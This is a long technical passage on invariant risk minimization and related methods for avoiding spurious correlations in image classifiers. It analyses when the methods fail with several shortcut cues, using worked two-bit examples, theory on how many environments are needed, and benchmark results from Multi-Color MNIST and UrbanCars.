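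EIIL can also fail when colour and shape do not swap roles. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in ColoredMNIST, which is the shape flip rate in the two-bit model. Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. At that noise level, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model relies on shape. EIIL then separates the images by whether shape matches the label, and colour looks like the stable feature. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour rule, EIIL did well at every noise level, but writing that rule requires knowing which cue is spurious.

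This is awkward for a method meant to work when nobody knows the cue. EIIL helps if ordinary training has relied on the spurious cue and can do harm if it hasn't, and the pooled data don't show which has happened. The reference model need not rely on the cue alone, since ERM also makes some use of the birds in Waterbirds. But even there, Creager and colleagues got better environments from reference models they had not fully trained, probably because networks learn background colour early. This adds the choice of when to stop training, which they suggest making with validation data that contain the kind of shift expected at test time.

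Later methods keep some version of the assumption. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses EIIL to split the data and likewise needs a biased base model to get environments in which the spurious correlation differs. Learning from failure (2020) deliberately trains a biased model and uses its errors to reweight the data for a second model. As Grunenwald and colleagues note, it assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than the ones the task needs. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the method scored 21.2% on the original task and 74.2% on the exchanged one, so it seems to have relied on colour in both.

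Lin and colleagues' own method replaces the assumption with an additional variable for each example, such as the time or place of recording. It learns a split that depends only on that variable, so it cannot simply separate the examples that a biased model gets wrong unless the variable happens to predict those errors. The method succeeds only if the spurious features are unstable across some split of this kind, which the designer has to know or hope is true.

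### Hospitals, years and other real environments

A defender of IRM could accept all of this and reply that ColoredMNIST is only a unit test, a small problem with a known answer that checks whether a method does what it was designed to do. Arjovsky and colleagues do present it as a synthetic task. The defender could add that nobody invents the environments in real data, where scans come from different hospitals and records from different years, so a relation that holds in all of them has passed a real test.

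Much of this is right. The exchanged dataset doesn't count against IRM, which found the stable feature in both versions, and the environment labels contain information that no analysis of the pooled data could recover. But success on ColoredMNIST has been a poor guide to performance on other datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that, with settings chosen on the test environment, average accuracy over DomainBed's seven datasets is 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM. IRM's lead comes entirely from ColoredMNIST, and ERM is ahead by about 1.8 points over the other six datasets.

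Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that in ColoredMNIST the environment changes the relation between image and label, whereas in their other six datasets it changes what the images look like and probably not how they relate to the labels. Those six datasets may therefore not be a good test of whether IRM can remove an unstable cue. But they do suggest that collecting data from different sources does not automatically produce the kind of variation IRM needs.

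Hospitals are the usual example of a natural environment. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks with real shifts, includes Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. With hospitals as environments, IRM, CORAL and group DRO did about as well as ERM or worse. The researchers chose the penalty weights by accuracy at a held-out hospital, and ended up with the smallest weight they tried for both IRM and CORAL. The result is noisy, since ERM's accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs that differed only in random seed.

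More basically, the core feature's relation to the label can itself change from one hospital to the next. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) compared models across several collections of chest X-rays and concluded that they generalized poorly because of a shift in the labels rather than the images. Suppose the visible signs of a disease disagree with the recorded diagnosis in 20% of cases at one hospital and 30% at another, because their doctors or record systems apply the term differently, while a mark left by the scanner disagrees with the diagnosis in 15% of cases at both. These are the flip rates of the exchanged example, so IRM would keep the scanner mark and discard the signs of disease.

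Experiments on text suggest that natural environments often differ in ways that do not help IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues describe an earlier study in which IRM brought little benefit when the environments were the natural genres of a dataset of sentence pairs. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Grunenwald and colleagues also use constructed environments in their own experiments, and leave natural ones to future work. They found that even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between environments could help, and that IRM's accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. With no difference, IRM is no better than ERM.

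Data from real environments, such as different hospitals or years, can show which relations are stable across those particular environments. A stable relation may not be the one the designer wants, depending on what differed between the environments. Finding out what differed requires knowing how people collected and labelled the data.

### When a stable correlation is unwanted

Sometimes the designer would reject a feature even if its relation to the label were perfectly stable. In CelebA, about 94% of the blond people in the training images are women. The correlation also holds in the test images, which come from the same collection, and nothing suggests that it would vanish in new photographs of celebrities. Gender in CelebA therefore barely counts as spurious under the persistence definition.

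Bell and Wang argue that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although they doubt that using it to classify hair colour would do much representational harm. Using worst-group accuracy reflects a related judgement that mistakes about the few blond men matter as much as mistakes about everyone else. That judgement is reasonable, but it is a decision about how a classifier should treat people, and measuring the correlation could not establish it.

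Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang sampled, 80 (28%) justified concern about spurious correlations by potential harm, and 53 (18%) by the fact that a person would not use the feature. Relying on a feature can cause harm even when its correlation with the label is stable. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be toxic. A filter that relies on this correlation will also remove harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. Similarly, most nurses are women, and whether an image generator should reproduce that proportion depends on whether its makers want to show the world as it is or as it might become.

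Benchmarks without a moral dimension also involve judgements. Waterbirds treats the background as irrelevant, though a birdwatcher would reasonably count a lake as evidence for a duck. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a man posing with a fish he caught. The only correct label is "tench", the species of fish. The set of available labels therefore makes the man part of the background, though a person describing the picture would probably mention him first.

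Invariance methods can take such judgements into account only if the environments reflect them. If the relation between gender and hair colour is equally strong in every environment, IRM's penalty does not discourage the model from using gender. Someone has to decide that gender should not count, and then either label it or build environments in which the relation changes.

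## Why a few environments cannot rule out several cues

IRM can reject colour in ColoredMNIST because the relation between colour and the label differs between the training environments. With a second cue, one cue's relation to the label may change while the other's stays fixed, or both may change in ways that cancel. A small extension of Kamath and colleagues' two-bit model shows both problems.

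Suppose each image also has a white or black patch in one corner. Like shape and colour, the patch has the value +1 or −1 and its own flip rate. Given the label, the three features flip independently. Shape still has a flip rate of 0.25. The figures in the next two examples follow from these definitions and do not come from a paper.

### A cue that stays the same

Suppose colour has flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two environments, as in ColoredMNIST, and the patch has a flip rate of 0.1 in both.

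| What the representation keeps | Feature value | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | +1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Patch | +1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shape and patch | Both +1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Shape and patch | Shape +1, patch −1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All three | Shape and colour +1, patch −1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Colour fails IRM's test because the average label for a given colour differs between the environments, while shape, the patch and the two together all pass. Among the predictors that pass, IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss. The loss is 0.375 for shape alone, 0.180 for the patch alone and 0.161 for both. A check of every way to group the eight possible inputs found no invariant predictor with a lower loss, so IRM uses both shape and the patch.

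When shape and patch disagree, the prediction's sign follows the patch, so the classifier is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time if the patch's flip rate rises to 0.9. ERM learns a majority vote of the three features. The next table compares the two classifiers when a cue reverses, meaning its flip rate becomes 0.9. If colour does not reverse, its flip rate is 0.15, its training average.

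| Test data | ERM | IRM | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 93.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Colour reverses | 70.5% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Patch reverses | 67.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| Both reverse | 14.5% | 10.0% | 75.0% |

IRM correctly ignores colour. But shape can outweigh the patch only when combined with colour, so IRM does far worse than ERM when only the patch's correlation with the label reverses.

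Requiring equal risks, as REx does, would not help, because the loss is already 0.161 in both environments. Adding a hundred more environments would not help either if the patch had a flip rate of 0.1 in all of them. The coverage of these environments, meaning the set of cues whose correlation with the label varies across them, includes colour but not the patch. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments that differ only in how the label shifts the average values of the spurious features. If those averages are identical in every environment, the invariant features cannot be identified from any amount of data.

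### Two cues that cancel

Now let both cues vary. Colour has a flip rate of 0.1 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, and the patch has 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Taken separately, both cues fail IRM's test. Their sum passes it:

| Sum of colour and patch | Share of images | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 37% | 0.946 | 0.946 |
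| 0 | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 37% | −0.946 | −0.946 |

Swapping the two flip rates changes which cue is wrong more often, but the sum is the same whichever one is wrong. Shape, the sum and the label have the same joint distribution in both environments, so no statistical test using only these three quantities could distinguish the environments.

ERM learns to use this sum without any invariance penalty. In the pooled data, colour is right and the patch wrong in 13% of images, and the reverse is true in another 13%. The cues therefore carry no information about the label when they disagree, so the best predictor follows them when they agree and follows shape otherwise. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss and satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM returns the ERM solution. IRMv1's penalty on it is also zero, whatever the penalty weight.

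Both cues are right in 72% of training images and both are wrong in 2%. In the remaining 26%, the cues disagree and the prediction follows shape, which is right 75% of the time. This adds 19.5 points, for a total accuracy of 91.5%. If both cues reverse, they are both right in only 2% of images, and accuracy falls to 21.5%.

A method that selects from a list of named variables would avoid this mistake. The relation with the label changes if the selection includes colour, the patch or both, so the method would keep only shape. IRM learns its own representation, so it can form the sum. It has to learn one because images come as pixels, without a list of variables.

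A third environment in which both cues have a flip rate of 0.1 breaks the cancellation. When both cues are +1, the average label there is 0.976 instead of 0.946, so the sum no longer satisfies the constraint. Among all the groupings, shape alone is now the best predictor that does. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives similar examples with two features, in which two environments leave two sets of features that both look invariant. The method's probability estimate splits between them until a third environment rules one out.

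### How exact the coincidence must be

Both examples depend on exact numbers. If the patch's flip rate were 0.10 in one environment and 0.11 in the other, the constant-patch predictor would violate IRM's constraint.

Kamath and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare in one sense. Their result assumes that the inputs can take only finitely many values and that the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment's parameters. An analytic function is very smooth, and its behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere. Under these assumptions, almost every choice of two training environments gives the full IRM objective the same set of invariant predictors as the whole family of environments. This holds because there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs, and each misleading group needs its own coincidence.

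The positive result of Kamath and colleagues depends on the smoothness of the family of environments. They construct a family that is continuous but not smooth, where training on every environment in the first quarter of the parameter range fails to rule out predictors that are invariant there but not in the rest. When the inputs can take infinitely many values, their positive result requires a continuum of training environments instead of two.

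Near-coincidences also cause problems in practice, because IRMv1 uses a finite penalty and a finite sample. For the patch with flip rates of 0.10 and 0.11, a predictor that uses shape and patch with the confidence appropriate to the average rate has squared gradients that sum to about 0.00006, and its total training loss is 0.42 lower than that of shape alone. Shape alone therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if the penalty weight exceeds about 7,000, compared with about 24 when the alternative is the colour-only predictor in the original task. With 1,000 images per environment, the standard error of each estimated flip rate would also be about 0.01, as large as the difference between the two rates.

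The "almost every" claim also depends on flip rates varying freely. A real cue may be constant because, for instance, all the hospitals in a dataset bought the same scanner.

### A model in which failure needs no coincidence

Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model with continuous features, where IRM can combine the cues with any weights it likes. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, core features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_s$. In environment $e$,

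$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Each feature has Gaussian noise around a mean that depends on the label. The core mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while the spurious mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The classifier's input is $x = f(z_c, z_s)$, from which the features can in principle be recovered. Each environment has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error.

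Let $d_s$ be the number of spurious dimensions and $E$ the number of training environments. When $f$ and the representation are linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the following:

- **$E > d_s$.** Under mild conditions on the environments, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and gives a useful classifier ignores the spurious features. The best predictor based on core features is the optimum.
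- **$E \le d_s$.** If the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint exactly, and has a lower training risk than the best core predictor. The optimum of IRM therefore relies on spurious features.

The proof of the second result uses a weighted sum of the spurious features. For a Gaussian feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$, the best coefficient in the classifier is $2m/v$. If $p$ is a vector of weights with length 1, the sum $p^\top z_s$ has mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best coefficient is therefore the same everywhere if, for some constant $\tilde\mu$,

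$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde{\mu} \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This gives one linear equation per environment and one unknown weight per spurious dimension. A solution always exists if there are no more equations than unknowns and the means are linearly independent.

For example, take two spurious features with noise variance 1 and means (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. Doubling the first and adding the second gives a mean of 5 in both environments, so the combination looks stable. Almost any other means would also allow such a combination with different weights, so the cues don't have to mirror each other. A classifier that uses only a core feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is right 84.1% of the time. Adding the weighted sum raises its accuracy to 99.3% in training, but accuracy falls to 5.1% if the spurious means change sign. In a third environment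 with means (3, 3), the sum would have a mean of 9 instead of 5. No other nonzero weights would give the same mean in all three environments.

In this failure, the probability of each label given the representation is the same in every training environment, so allowing a richer class of classifiers would not expose the problem. In the single-cue failure of IRMv1, by contrast, a predictor passes the invariance test only because the practical method compares it with rescaled versions of itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the results to REx and other alternatives.

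They also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best core predictor in every environment where the combined cue is strong enough. In the example, the weighted sum alone is correct 98.7% of the time.

A simulation with three core and six spurious dimensions agreed with the theory. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the core features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to five environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed when the correlations reversed. With six, it occasionally succeeded, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss. With seven or more, it did far better on reversed data. Even in this simple problem, IRM often converged to the ERM solution without careful tuning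 of the penalty weight and learning rate.

### General position

Arjovsky and colleagues had already recognized that environments must differ in enough ways, and they stated the requirement as *linear general position*. Suppose inputs have $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent directions. The number of environments must then exceed

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

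and the equations they impose on an invariant predictor must be sufficiently independent of one another. Each new environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions. Under this condition and a linear model, they prove that a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all valid environments.

With 10 core and 90 spurious dimensions and a representation of rank 10, the formula requires more than 100 environments, whereas the bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 91. The difference is much larger for inputs such as images, which have many more dimensions than underlying features, because the formula's bound grows with the input dimension. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the earlier theorem does not specify the rank of IRM's solution or cover what happens when there are too few environments.

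Their own version of general position requires that no environment's spurious mean be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1). A second condition concerns the variances. A constant cue violates the first requirement. If colour has means of 1, 2 and 3 in three environments and the patch always has a mean of 2, the three mean vectors lie on a line. Further environments that change only colour lie on the same line, so no more than two of these environments can meet the requirement together.

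Both papers point out that violations have probability zero if the environments' parameters come from a continuous distribution. But this offers little reassurance to someone who has data from five hospitals and does not know what the hospitals have in common.

### Why ColoredMNIST is a favourable case

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspect that in such problems, only a representation that extracts the causal features can make the average labels match in two different environments.

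ColoredMNIST has one binary cue and two environments, so it has more environments than spurious dimensions. In the two-bit model, any two environments with different colour flip rates rule out as much as a larger number would. Adding a patch removes this advantage if the patch's correlation with the label stays the same across environments or changes in the opposite direction to colour's.

The comparison with Rosenfeld and colleagues' count is only an analogy, because their features are Gaussian and their threshold is for linear representations, whereas colour and shape in the two-bit model are binary and the networks are non-linear. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem does not cover the two-bit model either because, as Kamath and colleagues note, flipping a label's sign is not the same as adding independent noise. The number of cues a person would list is also not the same as the number of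 spurious dimensions. A person may count a photograph's background as one cue, but its colour, texture and brightness can each vary separately.

### Non-linear representations

With non-linear representations, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a misleading classifier as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the spurious mean of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's data.
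2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the core features.
3. Outside them, let it output all the features, and apply the classifier that ERM would learn.

On the training data, this classifier behaves almost identically to the best core predictor. For one choice of radius, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most $e^{-d_s/8}$, which for 200 spurious dimensions is less than one in 70 billion. IRMv1's penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that share, so the difference would not show up in any realistic sample. But in a new environment whose spurious mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the classifier behaves like ERM and is almost always wrong if the correlations also reverse strongly enough.

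The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it, and a network may have no tendency to divide the inputs this way. More environments would help if they roughly covered the range of future ones, though Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well.

### Fewer environments, stronger assumptions

A later method, *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021), needs fewer environments because it uses the covariances of the features, which IRM ignores. These describe how much the features vary and how they vary together. In each round, the algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, match across the environments in that group. A combination of spurious features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round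 removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$. In the same model, IRM can still fail with as many as $d_s$ environments.

The guarantee assumes that every environment adds its own random variation to the covariances of all the spurious features. It therefore does not cover a cue whose distribution never changes, which is the simplest case in which IRM fails.

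*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) finds the core features directly in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Its ISR-Mean method averages the inputs with one label in each environment. These averages differ only along spurious directions, so the remaining directions are the core ones. ISR-Cov does the same with covariances and needs only two environments in this model. A version for several classes gains information from each class.

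| Method | Environments needed | What must vary |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | $d_s + 1$ | Spurious means and variances |
| ISR-Mean | $d_s + 1$ | Spurious means |
| ISR-Multiclass, $k$ classes | $d_s/k$ (rounded up) $+\ 1$ | Spurious means, across classes and environments |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows with $\log d_s$ | Spurious covariances, at random in every environment |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | Spurious variance |

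The covariance test gives different results on the two patch examples, which are not Gaussian. In the cancelling example, given the label, the variance of colour rises from 0.36 to 0.64 between the environments, that of the patch falls from 0.64 to 0.36, and that of shape stays at 0.75. The test would therefore reject both cues and keep shape, even with only two environments. In the constant-patch example, the conditional variance of the patch is 0.36 in both environments, so the test would keep the patch.

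Recent work on causal models shows the same dependence on assumptions. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the causal graph of any acyclic model with invertible mechanisms, if those mechanisms are the same in all the environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists conditions for identifying the stable predictors. Leaving out a true predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must make the relation vary across environments, and spurious predictors must not compensate exactly for a missing true one. The constant patch violates the second of these conditions.

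Choosing the smallest invariant set of features does not always exclude extra cues. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the direct causes of the label are the smallest such set, but only under two separate conditions on the environments. Larger sets are also invariant if they contain all the direct causes and no effects of the label. With the constant patch, this rule would not determine which cue to keep, because shape alone and the patch alone both pass the invariance test. IRM minimizes loss, not the number of features, so it keeps any stable cue that improves prediction.

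In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many environments, drawn at random from some family, a learner needs to find a classifier with acceptable error on nearly all the others. Their method minimizes the error in the worst training environment instead of trying to identify stable features. The number of environments needed is roughly proportional to what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some available classifier has clearly acceptable error on all the environments in one part and unacceptable error on all those in the other. The dimension is small when the environments are similar, even if the classifiers are complex.

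The guarantee applies to environments drawn the same way as the training environments. If the patch reverses in one environment out of five, a random sample of twenty has a 98.8% chance of including at least one reversal, and a classifier that follows the patch will be wrong on 90% of the images in each reversed environment. But if the patch never reverses in the places where people collect data, the sample will contain no sign of the problem, however many environments it includes.

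## Experiments with several shortcuts at once

The calculations for colour and patch assume that the flip rates are known and that the method finds its exact optimum. Experiments with two or more cues show how trained networks behave. Most of these experiments test group methods, and the few that include IRM train it on environments very different from those in ColoredMNIST.

### Two colours on every digit

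*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, the most direct extension of ColoredMNIST. The left half of each background has one colour and the right half another. In training, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. The labels are the ten digits themselves, so a model could in principle classify every image by shape.

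The table gives test accuracy for ERM, for learning from failure and for EIIL, which here passes its inferred environments to IRM.

| Test images | ERM | Learning from failure | EIIL with IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours match | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Only the left colour matches | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% |
| Only the right colour matches | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% |
| Neither colour matches | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
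| Average of the four | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% |

Learning from failure replaced the left-hand colour shortcut with the right-hand one. Its scores almost exactly match those of a rule that uses only the right-hand colour. The biased model it uses to reweight the data identified images with a misleading left-hand colour perfectly, but did no better than chance at identifying those with a misleading right-hand colour.

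EIIL's average accuracy is 12 points higher than ERM's, but most of the gain comes from images where the right-hand colour still predicts the digit. When neither colour matches the digit, EIIL's accuracy is about 10%, the same as random guessing. Li, Hoogs and Xu's proposed method had the highest accuracy on those images, at only 16.0%.

Researchers still use the dataset. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) uses it to test a method that needs one auxiliary classifier for each colour, so the user has to know about both colours.

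*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports a more encouraging result on MultiColorMNIST, a dataset in which each image has 32 colour patches that all predict the digit in training. Each network learned only some of the patches. Combining the outputs of several networks raised accuracy on shifted data, but helped little when each image had only one patch. Presumably this works only while enough of the patches still predict the digit, since the combined output would also be wrong if all 32 were misleading.

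### UrbanCars

Digits with coloured backgrounds are easy to control but unrealistic. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) applies the two-cue design to composite photographs in a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image has a car in the centre, a second object to its right, and a scene behind them. The label is the car's type, either "urban" (such as sedans and hatchbacks) or "country" (trucks and vans). The background is also either urban (such as an alley or crosswalk) or country (such as a forest road), and the second object is either urban (such as a fireplug or stop sign) or country (such as a cow or horse).

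In training, the background matches the label in 95% of images and so does the object, independently of each other within each class. With two classes, this makes eight groups:

| Background | Object | Share of each class | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Does not match | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches | Does not match | 4.75% | 190 |
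| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 10 |

The test set has 125 images in each group. Li and colleagues compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups as in training, and subtract it from the accuracy on three kinds of image. The background gap uses images where only the background doesn't match, the object gap uses images where only the object doesn't match, and the combined gap uses images where neither matches. A large negative gap suggests reliance on the cue.

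ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82.3% when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points to 86.4% when only the object was, and by 69.2 points to 28.4% when both were. The network behaves roughly like a majority vote over car, background and object, so it is usually wrong only when both cues are misleading.

Three gaps are used because the worst group is normally one where both cues mislead, so worst-group accuracy does not measure performance on the six groups where at most one cue misleads. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists earlier UrbanCars results by average and worst-group accuracy. EIIL had an average of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 97.6% and 28.4% for ERM. These two measures do not show that EIIL did worse than ERM on images where only the object misleads. Its accuracy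 on those images was 70.8%, compared with 86.4% for ERM, and its object gap was −24.7, compared with −11.2.

The name "worst-group" is misleading for those two figures, which equal the in-distribution accuracy plus the combined gap and therefore average over the two classes. They are not comparable with the figures from Alavi, who rebuilt UrbanCars with the official generator and reports the lowest accuracy among the eight groups. In Alavi's experiment, ERM scored 20.0% on that measure, although its accuracy averaged over both classes was 37.1% when neither cue matched.

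### Labels for both cues, or for only one

Li and colleagues tested four group methods, first with labels for both cues and then with labels for one. Two of the methods were group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The third, subsampling, discards images until all groups are the same size. The fourth, domain-independent training, fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue or cues.

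| Method | Cues labelled | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
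| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
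| Deep feature reweighting | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

With labels for both cues, every method reduced all three gaps. Part of this reduction is an artefact, because a gap also shrinks when in-distribution accuracy falls. Group DRO correctly classified 80.7% of images where only the background was misleading, slightly fewer than ERM, and subsampling correctly classified only 66.4%. Subsampling can keep only as many images per group as the smallest group has, which leaves 80 of the 8,000 training images.

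Deep feature reweighting was also short of balanced data, because Li and colleagues refitted its last layer on a balanced subsample of the training images. When Alavi refitted the layer on balanced validation images instead, the combined gap was only −3.6. The weak 2023 result was therefore probably due more to the amount of balanced data than to the method.

When methods had labels for only one cue, their gap for the other cue was larger than ERM's in all eight cases, a pattern called the Whac-a-Mole effect. Group DRO with background labels correctly classified 69.1% of images where only the object was misleading, compared with 86.5% for the comparable ERM network. When both cues were misleading, Group DRO reached 39.5% and ERM 29.3%, so worst-group accuracy would have shown only the improvement.

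Each gap is measured on 250 test images, which gives a sampling error of about two points. The increases for deep feature reweighting, 2.3 and 3.7 points, would be weak evidence alone, but for the other three methods the gap for the neglected cue grew by 16 to 45 points, much more than the sampling error. The choice of validation labels does not seem to explain the increases either. When Li and colleagues picked the ERM network using labels for one cue instead of both, its gaps changed by less than a point.

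The effect also occurs with methods that don't target a shortcut. CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image onto another, narrowed the object gap to −4.8 but widened the background gap to −45.0.

Alavi's 2026 rerun found the same pattern for "just train twice", which gives extra weight to images that an early model gets wrong. Compared with ERM, the background gap shrank from −8.3 to −1.2, while the object gap grew from −10.1 to −16.4. The standard deviation over three runs was 4.7 points, so the growth in the object gap is suggestive at best.

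Even complete labels become less useful as the number of cues grows. In another of Alavi's experiments, photographs of cats and dogs carry a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each matching the label in 95% of training images. Among 8,000 images, the expected number in which all four cues fail to match the label is 0.05. Group DRO cannot raise the weight of a group with no images in it, and its worst-group accuracy was 34.4%, although about 73% is achievable from the animals alone. Deep feature reweighting reached 43.6%.

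### EIIL after one epoch or two

The environments that EIIL infers depend on its reference model. Li and colleagues trained that model for one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and did the same for Just Train Twice.

| Method | Epochs of the early model | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
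| Just train twice | 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just train twice | 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Training for one more epoch reversed which cue EIIL suppressed. When both cues were misleading, accuracy was 50.6% in one case and 45.9% in the other, so the two networks would look fairly similar to a user who checked only that number.

To find out why, Li and colleagues compared ERM's early predictions with the labels for background, object and car on balanced validation images, where chance agreement is 50%. After one epoch, the predictions agreed with the background label in 82.6% of images, the object label in 60.6% and the car label in 55.2%. After two epochs, they agreed with the background and object labels in about 71% of images each, and with the car label in about 63%.

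A reference model from the first epoch therefore mostly makes mistakes where the background misleads. The environments inferred from it differ in the background, so the final network learns to avoid the background cue but not the object. A second epoch makes the object easier to detect in the reference model's mistakes. This explanation fits the first row of the table well but the second row less well, because the two-epoch model still followed the background as often as the object. Equal reliance should have led to some improvement on both cues, but the background gap was worse than ERM's.

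Without images labelled for both cues, a user has no obvious way to choose between training the reference model for one epoch and for two. Li and colleagues had such labels and used them to decide when to stop training the final network. Alavi used no cue labels and trained EIIL to a fixed last epoch, again with a one-epoch reference model. EIIL then did little better than ERM, with gaps of −7.2, −10.1 and −55.9, against −8.3, −10.1 and −61.4 for ERM.

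Neither UrbanCars experiment tests IRM, because both used group DRO for the final training.

### IRM's own results

Alavi's appendix includes results for IRM on UrbanCars. Each of the four combinations of background and object served as one environment, so IRM had labels for both cues. The penalty had a weight of 100 and was switched on after 500 training steps. In-distribution accuracy was 95.4%, and the background, object and combined gaps were −10.9, −6.1 and −26.5.

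The combined gap is less than half of ERM's −61.4. The background gap is slightly worse than ERM's −8.3, but its standard deviation over three runs was 4.1 points, so it may not have changed. Replacing the background with one of the other type changed 14.0% of IRM's predictions and 22.9% of ERM's, which suggests that IRM reduced reliance on the background.

The next table gives IRM's worst-group accuracy on this benchmark and the single-cue ones. The environments were the values of the spurious cue for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the two environments that come with the dataset for Spawrious.

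| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 77.1% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 34.3% | 87.6% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one (hard) | 55.1% | 47.0% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many (hard) | 34.1% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 66.7% | 80.5% |

IRM's one large gain over ERM came on the benchmark with two cues. This does not refute the argument about insufficient environments, because the environments here covered both cues. The experiment did not test IRM on environments that differed only in background. The comparison favoured IRM in one respect, since its stopping point was chosen using group-labelled validation images, while ERM ran to the last epoch. However, no method had its settings tuned, which may have hurt IRM because it is sensitive to the penalty weight.

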